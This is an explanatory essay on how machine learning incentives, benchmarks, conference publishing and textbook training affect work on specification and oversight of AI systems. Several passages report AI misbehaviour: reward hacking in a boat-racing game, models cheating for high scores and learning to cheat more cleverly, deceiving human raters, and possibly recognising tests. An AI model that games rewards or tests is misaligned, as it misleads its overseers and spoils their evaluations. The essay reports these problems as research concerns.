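# How machine learning research incentives and training affect attention to alignment problems

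## How machine learning research works, and what it is said to neglect

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which systems acquire their behaviour from examples. To build a spam filter, for example, a programmer collects messages that people have already sorted, then runs a procedure that adjusts the filter until it sorts them the same way. The programmer does not write rules for recognising spam. Most current artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots and image generators, is built this way.

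Much machine learning research consists of making systems score higher on a fixed measure. Critics have argued that researchers' training, and the rewards they then get from universities, conferences and companies, leave too few people working on what the measure should be or how to tell if it is wrong. Those questions are part of the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend.

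### Objectives and benchmarks

Training needs a number to improve. Researchers call it the objective: the quantity that training raises (a reward) or lowers (a loss). In the simplest case a model f has adjustable parameters θ, and people have supplied the right answers y₁ … yₙ for a set of inputs x₁ … xₙ. The loss is then the average error,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ),

where ℓ measures how far one answer falls from the right one. The training procedure works out which small change to each parameter would lower L, makes the change and starts again, often many thousands of times. The purpose behind the loss appears nowhere in this loop. If one setting of the parameters does what the designer wanted and another exploits a quirk of the examples, and both have the same loss, the loss gives no reason to prefer the one the designer had in mind.

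A benchmark applies the same idea to judging research rather than training a system. It is a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or methods. Typically its makers publish some examples for training and set others aside for the test. Any group can then build a system, run the test and see whether it beats the previous best score. This is quick and inexpensive, and it lets people who have never met settle arguments. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) credits a handful of benchmark datasets with shaping some of the most significant developments in the field.

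They also set out what a benchmark must do to deserve that influence. They define a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and an expected mapping between them. The task may be something people need done, such as transcribing speech, in which case the test examples must resemble what the system would meet in use. Or it may stand for a more general ability, in which case somebody has to show that success depends on that ability. Benchmark makers have often skipped this step. Paullada and colleagues describe experiments in which models still found the "right" answers in reading-comprehension datasets after the experimenters had scrambled the words, which means the scores did not measure comprehension.

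A flawed test does limited damage if researchers treat it as one piece of evidence among several. The critics object to benchmark culture, the practice of judging research mainly by scores on shared benchmarks.

### From doctoral student to conference paper to job

A doctoral student in machine learning joins a supervisor's group and spends several years trying to publish papers at a few annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The student submits a paper by a fixed deadline, a few reviewers read it, and a decision follows within months. *Beyond Journals* (2026) describes a typical paper at top computer science conferences as having nine pages of main text and an appendix of any length, and puts acceptance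 rates between 10% and 20%. Accepted papers bring credit, which is the recognition a researcher gains from work in the form of publications, citations, jobs and grants. A student who graduates with several accepted papers can apply for posts at universities and company laboratories, while one who spent those years on a question that never became a paper has much less to show a hiring committee.

In most sciences the journal article is the main record, and a conference talk is a preview of it. Computer science is the only field in which conference publications play the central role, according to a German Research Foundation report cited in *Beyond Journals*. This is partly because conferences are fast. *Viewpoint* (2011) says that journals certify that work is sound, while conferences get it quickly to the people who can use it. Conferences have dominated since the early 1980s, and *Development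 of Computer Science Disciplines* (2011) adds another reason, which is that the field produces more papers than its journals could handle.

University administrators were used to counting journal articles and had to be persuaded to credit conference papers. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (2021), a history of conference publishing in American computing, recounts that the Computing Research Association issued a two-page memo in 1999 recommending that administrators weigh other products of research alongside journal publications in promotion and tenure decisions. The memo drew heavily on a 1994 National Research Council report. Conference papers had gained enough acceptance by 2018 that *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018) described them as a formal basis for hiring, promotion and tenure.

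A researcher's prospects depend largely on what a few conferences accept. *Development of Computer Science Disciplines* repeats an older complaint that low acceptance rates favour safe, incremental, technical papers over papers that open directions outside a conference's established core. The complaint predates most of today's alignment research and applies to any unfamiliar topic. It is also hard to check, because a proper test would need both the rejected papers and those that were never written.

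These conferences have meanwhile become very large. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, and classed 92% of the papers from the whole period as empirical rather than theoretical. NeurIPS alone published about 5,286 papers in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). This growth strains peer review, and *Position* (2025), a critique of the conference system, argues that the system favours quantity over depth. A hurried reviewer can check a table of benchmark scores in minutes but needs longer to judge an argument that the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

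### A recommender trained on clicks

Critics repeatedly raise two parts of the alignment problem, specification and oversight. Specification means stating what a system should do in a form that developers can use to train or test it. Oversight means that people, or tools acting for them, check and correct what the system does. Both can go wrong without anyone making an obvious mistake, as a video site's recommender shows.

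The owners of a video site want viewers to find videos they will be glad to have watched. The site records clicks but not whether viewers were glad, so its engineers train a model to predict how likely a given viewer is to click on a given video, and they show the videos with the highest predictions first. Suppose a viewer would click on a lurid thumbnail 12% of the time and regret it, and on a useful tutorial 8% of the time and be pleased. The recommender ranks the lurid video higher, which is correct by its objective. A more capable model would estimate both probabilities more precisely but still rank the lurid video higher. This is why researchers distinguish a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, from whether it does what people intend.

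Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) use the same case in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They write that clicks and watch time are easy to measure but often leave out wellbeing and work against it. Some platforms that maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment ended up addicting many of their users. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They also describe a system trained on the score in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it kept earning points while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

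The engineers could choose a better stand-in, such as watch time or a survey that asks viewers whether a video was worth it. But people watch things they regret, and only some viewers answer surveys. Each replacement corrects some of the mismatch between the stand-in and what the engineers want but may introduce a new one, which is why specification is a research problem.

An employee assigned to check the recommender opens one viewer's page and sees ten videos, all of them legal, popular and related to things the viewer has watched before, so there is nothing to flag. Any harm would lie in the effect of several months of such pages and in the videos that never appeared on them, and the employee can't see either by looking at the page. The employee might consult the site's performance dashboard, but if it reports clicks, it repeats the error.

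The difficulty grows when the output is something the checker could not have produced, such as a long program or a proof. Methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check are called scalable oversight. They are important for chatbots because developers commonly use human approval as part of the training objective. People compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that such an objective is open to deception, since an answer that only looks right gets the same approval as one that is right. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of this training method, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the worry has come true. He says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach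 a model to cheat more cleverly.

### Why the problems count as open

This does not mean that today's systems usually misbehave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that most current language models seemed to him pretty well aligned, but that he worried about later ones. The harder question is how to establish that a model is aligned, and Anthropic's own attempt is instructive.

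Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. The argument relies on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that testing has missed. The report also lists its weak points, including the possibility that models recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes.

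METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They described their own review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

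OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly explains that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so the company relies on proxies, and that how well those proxies carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might undermine human control, and that good results on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught the models to game them. The tests meant to catch the recommender's problem can therefore have the same problem themselves.

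### Three claims in one

The criticism of machine learning research combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that researchers give alignment problems too little attention, or focus on the wrong ones. The second is that their training and incentives are responsible. The third is that different courses and different ways of evaluating research would change what they work on.

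Counts of papers, researchers and money bear on the claim about attention. They can show a trend, such as the roughly 25-fold rise between 2019 and 2026 in the share of papers at the main conferences classed as safety research by one count or another. They can also show that work is unevenly distributed. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2021 that most research on deliberate attacks assumed an attacker who could alter an input only very slightly, such as by changing an image's pixels by invisible amounts. That assumption keeps experiments clean, but someone disguising a malicious program has no need to keep the change small. A finding that work had spread across the hard problems, including those without a convenient score, would count against the claim that it is lopsided.

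Whether attention is too low is harder to establish, because that requires a standard for how much is enough, which a count of papers can't provide. Depending on how tractable the problems are and how far off dangerous systems are, five per cent of the field might be ample or fifty per cent too little. One possible standard is whether safety work is ready before the systems that need it. In support of this, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Another standard is whether developers can show that a model is safe for some reason other than its limited capabilities. By that standard, METR's review points to a shortfall in results, though not necessarily in effort, since a hard problem can stay unsolved even with many people working on it.

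The most useful evidence on the causal claim would come from following the same researchers as their incentives change, or from comparing similar researchers who face different ones. It is not enough to find that people neglect oversight in a field that rewards benchmark scores, because the problems may be hard to make progress on, or employers may want something else. People who enjoy raising a score may also choose machine learning for that reason, so the neglect could reflect who enters the field rather than what happens to them there (a selection effect).

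*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides each paper equally among its authors, so that the number of papers equals the number of authors times their average output. By this measure, growth in the number of authors accounted for 101.4% of the increase in ICLR submissions between 2017 and 2025, while output per author fell slightly. On the preprint server arXiv, many of the computer science authors active in 2021 had no paper there in 2025. Newcomers had more than replaced them, and most of the newcomers had already published elsewhere. With this much turnover, a field's topics can shift without any researcher changing what they work on. The claim that incentives lead researchers to neglect alignment problems would look weak if researchers who do not depend on conference papers neglected them to the same degree, or if work on them grew quickly while the incentives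 stayed the same.

Testing the claim that reform would increase attention to alignment requires an actual change and a comparison. One conference might change its rules while a similar one does not, or a university might fill an oversubscribed course by lottery and compare the later papers of students who got in with those of students who did not. Reform could fail even if incentives are to blame, because a new course might be too weak to counter the job market. A large prize, meanwhile, could draw people to a problem that incentives had never kept them from. Evidence against reform would include superficial compliance, such as a rule on discussing risks that produces thousands of new paragraphs but doesn't change what researchers work on next.

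## Theoretical arguments that training and rewards steer researchers away from specification

The theoretical case against machine learning's training and incentives begins with two formulas that students learn early, one for learning from labelled examples and one for learning from rewards. Each formula has a term that specifies what the system should do, and students can master the rest without asking who chose that term or why.

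### Where the loss and the reward come from

The average error L(θ) introduced earlier is what textbooks call the empirical risk. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), start from a quantity that nobody can compute. This is the risk, the average loss of a predictor f over all the cases it could meet:

R[f] = E[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

Here X is an input, Y is the right answer and E stands for the average. Researchers have only a sample of cases, so they instead look for the predictor with the lowest L(θ), which is called empirical risk minimisation. Hardt and Recht draw three questions from it: which family of predictors to choose, how to find the best member efficiently, and whether a predictor that does well on the sample will also do well on new cases. A student can work on all three using whatever loss is given in the exercise.

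Yet the choice of loss function can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose that, out of 100 messages, one spam filter lets through three pieces of spam and loses no real mail, while another stops all the spam but loses two real messages. If every mistake counts as 1, the average losses are 0.03 and 0.02, and the second filter is better. If losing a real message counts as 10, they are 0.03 and 0.20, and the first is much better. Somebody has to ask the people who use the mailbox how much worse a lost message is than a piece of spam that gets through, because mathematics alone can't determine that.

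Hardt and Recht discuss the choice of loss in this chapter mostly as a matter of computation. Minimising the number of mistakes is intractable even for simple linear predictors, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute and hope that the number of mistakes falls too. The goal is still accuracy. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) defines the loss as the notion of error to optimise and refers readers elsewhere for what different losses are for, which is reasonable in a guide to proving error bounds.

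In reinforcement learning, a program observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and repeats. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy, written π. With R now standing for the reward, the aim is to find the policy that maximises

J(π; R) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps counts as 8.1. As *MLREF* (2026), a paper on writing reward functions with the help of language models, points out, R is the only term in this objective that is specific to the task. Everything the designer wants has to enter through it.

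Research on reward design often takes the measure of success as given. *MLREF* frames the problem as a search for the reward whose resulting policy scores highest on a fitness function, which measures how well the policy performs the task and is supplied in advance. A doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), concentrates on rewards that bring a system to optimal behaviour sooner. This work is useful, but it starts after somebody has decided what counts as optimal.

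Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, complains in *We need a field of reward function design* that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and spend the rest on how to maximise it. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), has slightly more, with about one page on goals and rewards and about three on designing reward signals, or roughly 1% of its 480 pages of text. The longer passage is in the last of 17 chapters, and Sutton and Barto recommend the first ten for a one-semester course, so a student could pass without reaching it. Page counts are a crude measure, because an algorithm takes more pages to explain than a warning does. Sutton and Barto also call reward design a critical part of any application, in a passage that Mathewson (2024) quotes in *The Reward Problem*.

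*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Knox and colleagues, offers some evidence on how people who know the second formula well choose R. It examined ten papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Only one fully described its reward function and the related settings, such as the discount factor and the conditions for ending a run. Eight of the research teams explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car drove acceptably.

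In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the stated goal is for it to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Even in this very simple world, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy differed significantly from the behavior they intended.

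Booth and colleagues trace part of the problem to the experts' tendency to grade each situation by how good it was, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose a designer gives half a point for each step when the agent is hungry but not thirsty, and a full point for each step when it is neither. This ranks the two states correctly, but if the food is far enough from the water, an agent can collect more points by staying at the water and drinking than by walking back and forth to eat. The study had no comparison group without training, so it can't show that training caused the error, but it does show that people skilled at maximising rewards can still write them badly.

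### Russell's criticism of the standard model

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "standard model" for the approach in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this model "a mistake" despite its achievements. He accepts that it suits puzzles and board games, where the objective is known. In other settings, he argues, people have very little chance of stating what they want completely and correctly, and a more capable machine is more dangerous if it pursues the wrong objective.

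In Russell's alternative, the machine is uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. In an invented example, a household robot assigns a 60% chance to its owner valuing an action at +10 and a 40% chance to the owner valuing it at −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, and the owner does so exactly when the action would be bad, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot certain that the action was worth +10 would calculate no benefit from waiting. The gain depends on the owner judging well, and Russell acknowledges that people's actions often don't reflect their preferences.

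Russell wants researchers to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and the other established areas of AI without assuming a fixed, known objective. He observes that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but kept assuming that it knew the objective perfectly.

The essay doesn't explain why they did so, but one of its observations weakens an explanation based on benchmarks. It observes that control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected losses and economists maximise utility. These disciplines share the same habit despite having different journals, job markets and ways of judging work. Machine learning may therefore have inherited the fixed objective along with its mathematics. Benchmarks probably didn't create the habit, though they could still help maintain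 it.

### Holtman's argument about careers

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher in Eindhoven, offers an explanation in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021). He starts from a division of labour common in computing. A specification team works out what the people affected by a system need and writes an unambiguous description of what the computer should do. An implementation team then makes the computer do it efficiently. Only the specification team has to deal with those people, who may want incompatible things and will judge any proposal partly by how it shifts power between them.

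Holtman gives the example of a company that uses a reinforcement learner to deal with customers and rewards it for profit. A regulator fines the company when mistreated customers complain. Suppose mistreating a customer saves €5 and a complaint brings a €100 fine. If a customer has a 10% chance of complaining, the expected fine is €10, so the system treats them properly. It mistreats a customer with a 1% chance, because the expected fine is only €1. Holtman considers multiplying fines by 100 inside the reward function. This protects the second customer, whose expected penalty rises to €100, but not one with a 0.01% chance of complaining, whose expected penalty is €1. Holtman thinks penalizing incorrect treatment itself would be safer. Someone would then have to get the company, its customers and the regulator to agree on what counts as incorrect treatment.

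Holtman's next premise is that many technologists would like a career in which they never have to do this, though he adds that others enjoy it. He gives no figures for either group.

Holtman argues that machine learning suits people who want to avoid specifying what an autonomous system should do, because mainstream research treats the reward function as the whole specification. This premise is well supported, since the reward function, R, is the only task-specific term in the formula. Holtman infers from it that writing the reward function falls outside the researcher's job, which is to build methods that maximise any reward function somebody supplies.

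That inference also assumes a convention that writing the reward doesn't count as a research contribution. Without that convention, a field could treat the reward as the whole specification and conclude that writing it was the most important job. The driving papers offer some evidence of such a convention. Their authors had all chosen reward functions and could describe them when Knox and colleagues asked, but nine of the ten papers didn't include a full description. However, ten papers on one application are a small sample.

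In this argument, benchmarks let researchers compete on measurable progress in maximising rewards, without anyone having to decide whose interests should prevail. The field therefore offers what Holtman calls a "politics-free career path", and the people who chose it for that reason will resist attempts to reintroduce politics.

Holtman's evidence for this resistance is personal experience. He reports that when one gently pushes technical experts to use the specification team's tools, the vast majority ignore, counter or deflect the pressure. He doesn't say how many people this involved or how experts in other branches of computing respond to a similar push. Some of those who resisted may have been busy, or unpersuaded by these particular tools. His account is a good reason to study the resistance, but it can't show how common it is or what causes it.

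Holtman also describes how researchers can avoid specification work while appearing enthusiastic. Suppose someone asks for an AI system that obeys the law. An old and workable method is to have programmers and lawyers translate the relevant laws into rules by hand and block any action that breaks them. Holtman expects a machine learning researcher to propose a project on training a neural network to translate the laws automatically. This is an interesting open problem, but the people who asked for the system would have to wait until it is solved.

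Holtman reports considerable enthusiasm among researchers for safety problems that fit within the implementation team's work, but he expects them to neglect the rest. He extends the complaint to alignment researchers, who he says often observe that no fallible person can write a fully correct reward function but seldom go on to write one that is as correct as possible. Fast growth in safety papers would therefore be compatible with the argument if most of the new papers concerned methods rather than what the methods should aim at.

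Holtman would rather treat many alignment problems as political problems, or as problems in systems engineering, the discipline that covers the whole path from specification to implementation. He writes that pushing machine learning researchers harder to change would be unkind and probably wouldn't work. In a forum post about the paper, also titled *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, he says that leaving the effects of machine learning on society to machine learning researchers is like leaving the effects of the steam engine to steam engineers. He accepts that some parts of alignment research belong to AI research.

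If Holtman is right, new courses for machine learning students would be aimed at the people least inclined to use them. Other professions could take over specification, but they would need to see and influence the reward functions that companies use, and Holtman notes that businesses may treat these as trade secrets.

### Learning the reward from people

One objection is that machine learning researchers do work on specification, by learning rewards from people. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews many studies of the subject. Some build a reward from several components, and others learn it from various kinds of human guidance, such as the comparisons between answers used in the chatbot training described earlier.

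In a common version of that training, researchers fit a reward r to the comparisons so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The fitting procedure chooses the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is empirical risk minimisation again, with comparisons as the examples. The reward, which was an input to the second formula, is now the output of the first.

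In 2021, Holtman expressed doubts about methods that learn a reward function from a human teacher. He writes that they usually assume the right reward function already exists in the teacher's head and that the system only has to extract it. These methods save money when they work, but he attributes much of the enthusiasm for them to a hope of automating the difficult conversations that specification would otherwise require.

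*The Reward Problem*, by Kory Mathewson of Google DeepMind, offers partial support. Mathewson complains that most reinforcement learning research presumes a meaningful reward, and says that finding one is a separate problem from maximising it. He proposes that researchers stop writing reward functions by hand, because the human effort needed for each new task is the bottleneck. This is close to the hope Holtman describes. But Mathewson also wants researchers to develop many new ways of asking people what they want, and raises the question of whose preferences end up in the reward, so his approach does not seem to avoid people.

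Holtman's remark about motives also doesn't show whether reward learning works, since a researcher who chooses it because they dislike meetings may still produce a better specification than a committee would. A more serious weakness is the assumption that a single teacher has a single reward in mind, because, as Mathewson notes, people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves.

Suppose 100 people compare a blunt answer with a gentle one, and 60 prefer the blunt one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this exactly when the rewards satisfy r(blunt) − r(gentle) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot that maximises r will then give the blunt answer to everyone, including the 40 who preferred the gentle one. Perhaps it should ask each user, or use the gentle answer when someone is upset. Researchers can build either, but the comparisons don't show which is right, and ten thousand more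 of the same kind wouldn't either. Someone still has to choose the raters, write their instructions and decide what to do when they disagree.

Companies now do some of this openly. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are long written statements of how a model should behave. The objection therefore refutes the claim that the field ignores specification. It does not refute the narrower claim that researchers take up the parts of specification they can turn into a learning problem with data and a score, and leave someone else to choose what data to collect.

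### Credit and the choice of problem

Holtman's argument relies on what researchers like, but philosophers of science have shown that the desire for credit alone can steer them. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher imagined a community choosing between two methods of solving a problem. The more people work on a method, the likelier it is to succeed, though each extra person adds less. If everyone picks the method most likely to succeed, nobody tries the other. But if n people share a method whose chance of success is p(n), each has a p(n)/n chance of being the one who succeeds and gets the credit, and that chance falls as the method gets crowded. Some researchers who want credit will therefore move to the less promising method because it has fewer rivals, and the community benefits from having people work on both.

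In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, so giving it no credit encourages researchers to allocate their efforts well.

Both models support a fairly optimistic view of ambitious research, but they assume that the research community can recognise a success and will reward it. That assumption is safe for a benchmark score but doubtful for a new way of checking whether an AI model's work is honest.

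A simple calculation shows the effect. Let a researcher compare projects by expected credit per month:

credit per month = chance of success × credit ÷ months

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a paper on a benchmarked problem takes six months, has a 60% chance of success and earns one unit of credit if it succeeds. A paper on an oversight problem without a benchmark earns two units if it succeeds, because the problem is more important. But it takes a year and has only a 30% chance of success, partly because reviewers may not agree that the researcher has solved anything. A good benchmark for the oversight problem would give the researcher quicker feedback and the reviewers something to check, so suppose it raises the chance to 50% and cuts the time to eight months. The last column assumes a doctoral student with 36 months left, who starts only projects there is time to finish and whose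 attempts succeed or fail independently.

| Project | Chance of success | Credit | Months | Credit per month | Chance of no success in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarked problem | 0.6 | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| Oversight problem, no benchmark | 0.3 | 2 | 12 | 0.05 | 34% |
| Oversight problem, good benchmark | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.125 | 6% |

Without a benchmark, work on the oversight problem earns half as much credit per month on average as work on its rival, even though each success earns twice as much, but adding a benchmark puts oversight ahead. Attempts to recruit researchers to safety by building benchmarks rely on this reasoning. They work only if the benchmark is good, because a bad one could raise the chance of publishing just as much while drawing people to a score that has little to do with oversight.

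Risk may matter more than expected credit. If a success on the unbenchmarked problem earned four units of credit instead of two, the two problems would be level at an expected 0.10 units a month, but the student would still face a 34% chance of finishing with nothing. Someone who needs at least one good paper to get a job might refuse that gamble almost regardless of the credit for success, while a professor with a permanent post could accept it. If incentives steer researchers away from problems without benchmarks, established researchers should take up such problems more readily than students do. A fair comparison would have to allow for other interests that established researchers may have developed over their careers.

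Crowding has the opposite effect, because each group becomes less likely to solve the benchmarked problem first as more groups work on it. Once the chance of success has fallen from 60% to 30%, the project yields an expected reward of 0.3 × 1 ÷ 6 = 0.05 a month, the same as the oversight problem without a benchmark. Any further crowding should lead researchers to switch to the oversight problem. Some researchers will therefore work on neglected problems even without reforms, which is a form of Kitcher's result. Crowding also limits a new benchmark's effect. Once newcomers have reduced the chance of success on the benchmarked oversight problem from 50% to 40%, it yields 0.10 a month and loses its advantage over an uncrowded rival.

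Credit can shape a field even when researchers don't calculate how to earn it. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated a population of laboratories. Those that put more effort into each study made fewer false discoveries but finished fewer studies. New laboratories were more likely to copy the methods of those that published more. Over many generations, effort fell and false discoveries multiplied, although no simulated scientist cheated or acted strategically. Replicating other laboratories' results slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

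Their model is about methods, so applying it to topics is an extrapolation. If research groups trained successors in proportion to their credit, and those successors kept their supervisors' topics, an even split between the first two projects in the table would become two to one after one generation and four to one after two, without any researcher switching topics. Crowding would slow this shift, as would students choosing different topics from their supervisors. The high turnover of authors in machine learning makes the mechanism plausible, but it also brings more opportunities for newcomers from elsewhere to disrupt it.

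### Other explanations for the same neglect

A shortage of work on specification and oversight would be consistent with all these arguments, but also with several explanations in which training and incentives have little or no effect.

The problems may also be harder. Difficulty and poor incentives both lower the chance of success in the credit formula, so the formula can't separate them. A 30% chance might mean that seven attempts in ten fail, or that most succeed but reviewers don't recognise it. If researchers who don't depend on papers try the problems and get nowhere, difficulty is the better explanation. The experiment by Booth and colleagues suggests that difficulty plays some part. The experts had a clear goal, an exact measure of success and no reviewers to please, but most still wrote a reward that failed to express the goal.

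Researchers may also have thought the problems less urgent. Russell himself wrote in 2022 that general-purpose AI was not close. Someone who agreed, and who worked on board games or image recognition, could reasonably have left uncertainty about objectives for later. If this explanation is right, attention to alignment should follow beliefs about risk. It should rise as systems become more capable, even if conferences and employers reward the same things as before, and researchers who worry more should do more alignment work. If the most worried researchers do no more of it than their colleagues, something other than a lack of urgency must be stopping them.

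Holtman's argument already includes the possible selection effect mentioned earlier, since the technologists in it dislike stakeholder politics before they pick a career. Which reforms would work depends on whether benchmarks change people's interests or mainly attract people who already have those interests. Different benchmarks or courses could reverse a change in interests, but a selection effect would have to be addressed through admissions and hiring, or by bringing in other professions, as Holtman suggests. Asking students about their interests at the start and end of a doctorate would help distinguish the two explanations, as long as the study also followed those who left.

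Byrnes reports a similar imbalance in the neuroscience that borrows from AI, where researchers study how the brain learns from reward but almost none study what its reward function is. If he is right, a conference system specific to machine learning can't be the whole explanation. However, this is one researcher's impression, and the two communities share ideas and probably people, so the comparison is weaker than one with an unrelated field.

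Finally, specification work may be done by other people, or by the same people without being published. Holtman points out that software engineering, systems engineering, and science and technology studies have developed many tools for specification. Any business that deploys an autonomous system has to decide what the system should do. Some celebrated machine learning results also involved a good deal of this work. Mathewson recounts how Sony's researchers trained a system to race cars in the video game Gran Turismo. When they rewarded it only for progress around the track, it would follow a fast opponent and collect points without trying to pass. They had to watch it drive, notice the problem and add a reward for overtaking.

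If this division of labour is the main explanation, counting papers on specification at machine learning conferences will exaggerate the neglect. The division could even be good, provided that the people who specify objectives and the people who implement them talk to each other. Checking this would require finding out who writes the objectives inside companies and whether they have the time, skills and authority to do it well.

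## Studies of what machine learning papers value and how researchers use datasets

If researchers leave the choice of objective to others, this should be visible in their papers, where they have to give a reason for working on a problem and a measure of success. Several groups have studied these reasons and measures by reading papers line by line or by counting the datasets researchers used.

### A hundred highly cited papers

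Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers because these reflect and shape what the field values. They chose conference papers because tight page limits force authors to decide what to emphasise. Sampling years a decade apart reduced the risk of mistaking a passing trend for a lasting pattern.

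The six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every property that a sentence presented as desirable in machine learning research. For example, they counted a claim of beating earlier methods towards performance. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added other values as they found them. After going through more than 3,500 sentences and merging near-synonyms, they had a list of 59 values.

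Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96 of the 100 papers, followed by generalisation, meaning success on new data or tasks (89), building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). The annotators also looked for values such as autonomy, justice and respect for persons, but no paper mentioned these three.

They also scored how each paper justified its project. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no societal need, and 17 named one without explaining how the work would meet it. Eleven gave some explanation and four gave a rigorous one, and the study reports these 15% as connecting their project to a societal need. Ninety-eight papers did not mention possible harm, one mentioned it and one discussed it.

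The papers also consistently measured performance as correctness averaged over individual predictions, with every prediction counting the same, and none of them discussed alternatives. The ranking of the two spam filters described earlier depended on this choice. This finding bears more directly on specification than a paper's failure to mention society, which may only mean that the paper is about mathematics. Reporting average accuracy means taking a position on which errors matter, and these papers did so by default.

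Two annotators scored 40% of the papers and gave the same answer 87% of the time, but some of that agreement would occur by chance because most values are absent from most sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.45 for the values in each paper, 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for negative potential. They agreed more closely on the order of the values across the whole set, so the ranking is more reliable than the score of any one paper.

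The figures cover famous papers from four years. The newest paper dates from 2019, before NeurIPS first required authors to write about broader impact and before chatbots came into wide use. In the largest follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, built word lists to detect the values automatically, and ran them on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision abstracts stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, which fits the earlier result. *Critical Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, a separate study of papers from prominent conferences, likewise found that the field relies on a small set of evaluation methods.

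Jiang and colleagues also found that, within computer science, research on how people use computers mentioned openness more often than the traditional areas did, and novelty and efficiency less often. Researchers in that area also publish largely through selective conferences, so conference publishing alone can't explain what machine learning papers emphasise.

Their study is not a strict replication. It labels abstracts automatically, but authors seldom have room in an abstract to discuss possible harms, and Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic labelling favours values that are easy to spot. The study also has no equivalent of the two scales for societal need and harm, so it can't be used to update the 15% or 1% figures.

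### What a paper reveals about its authors

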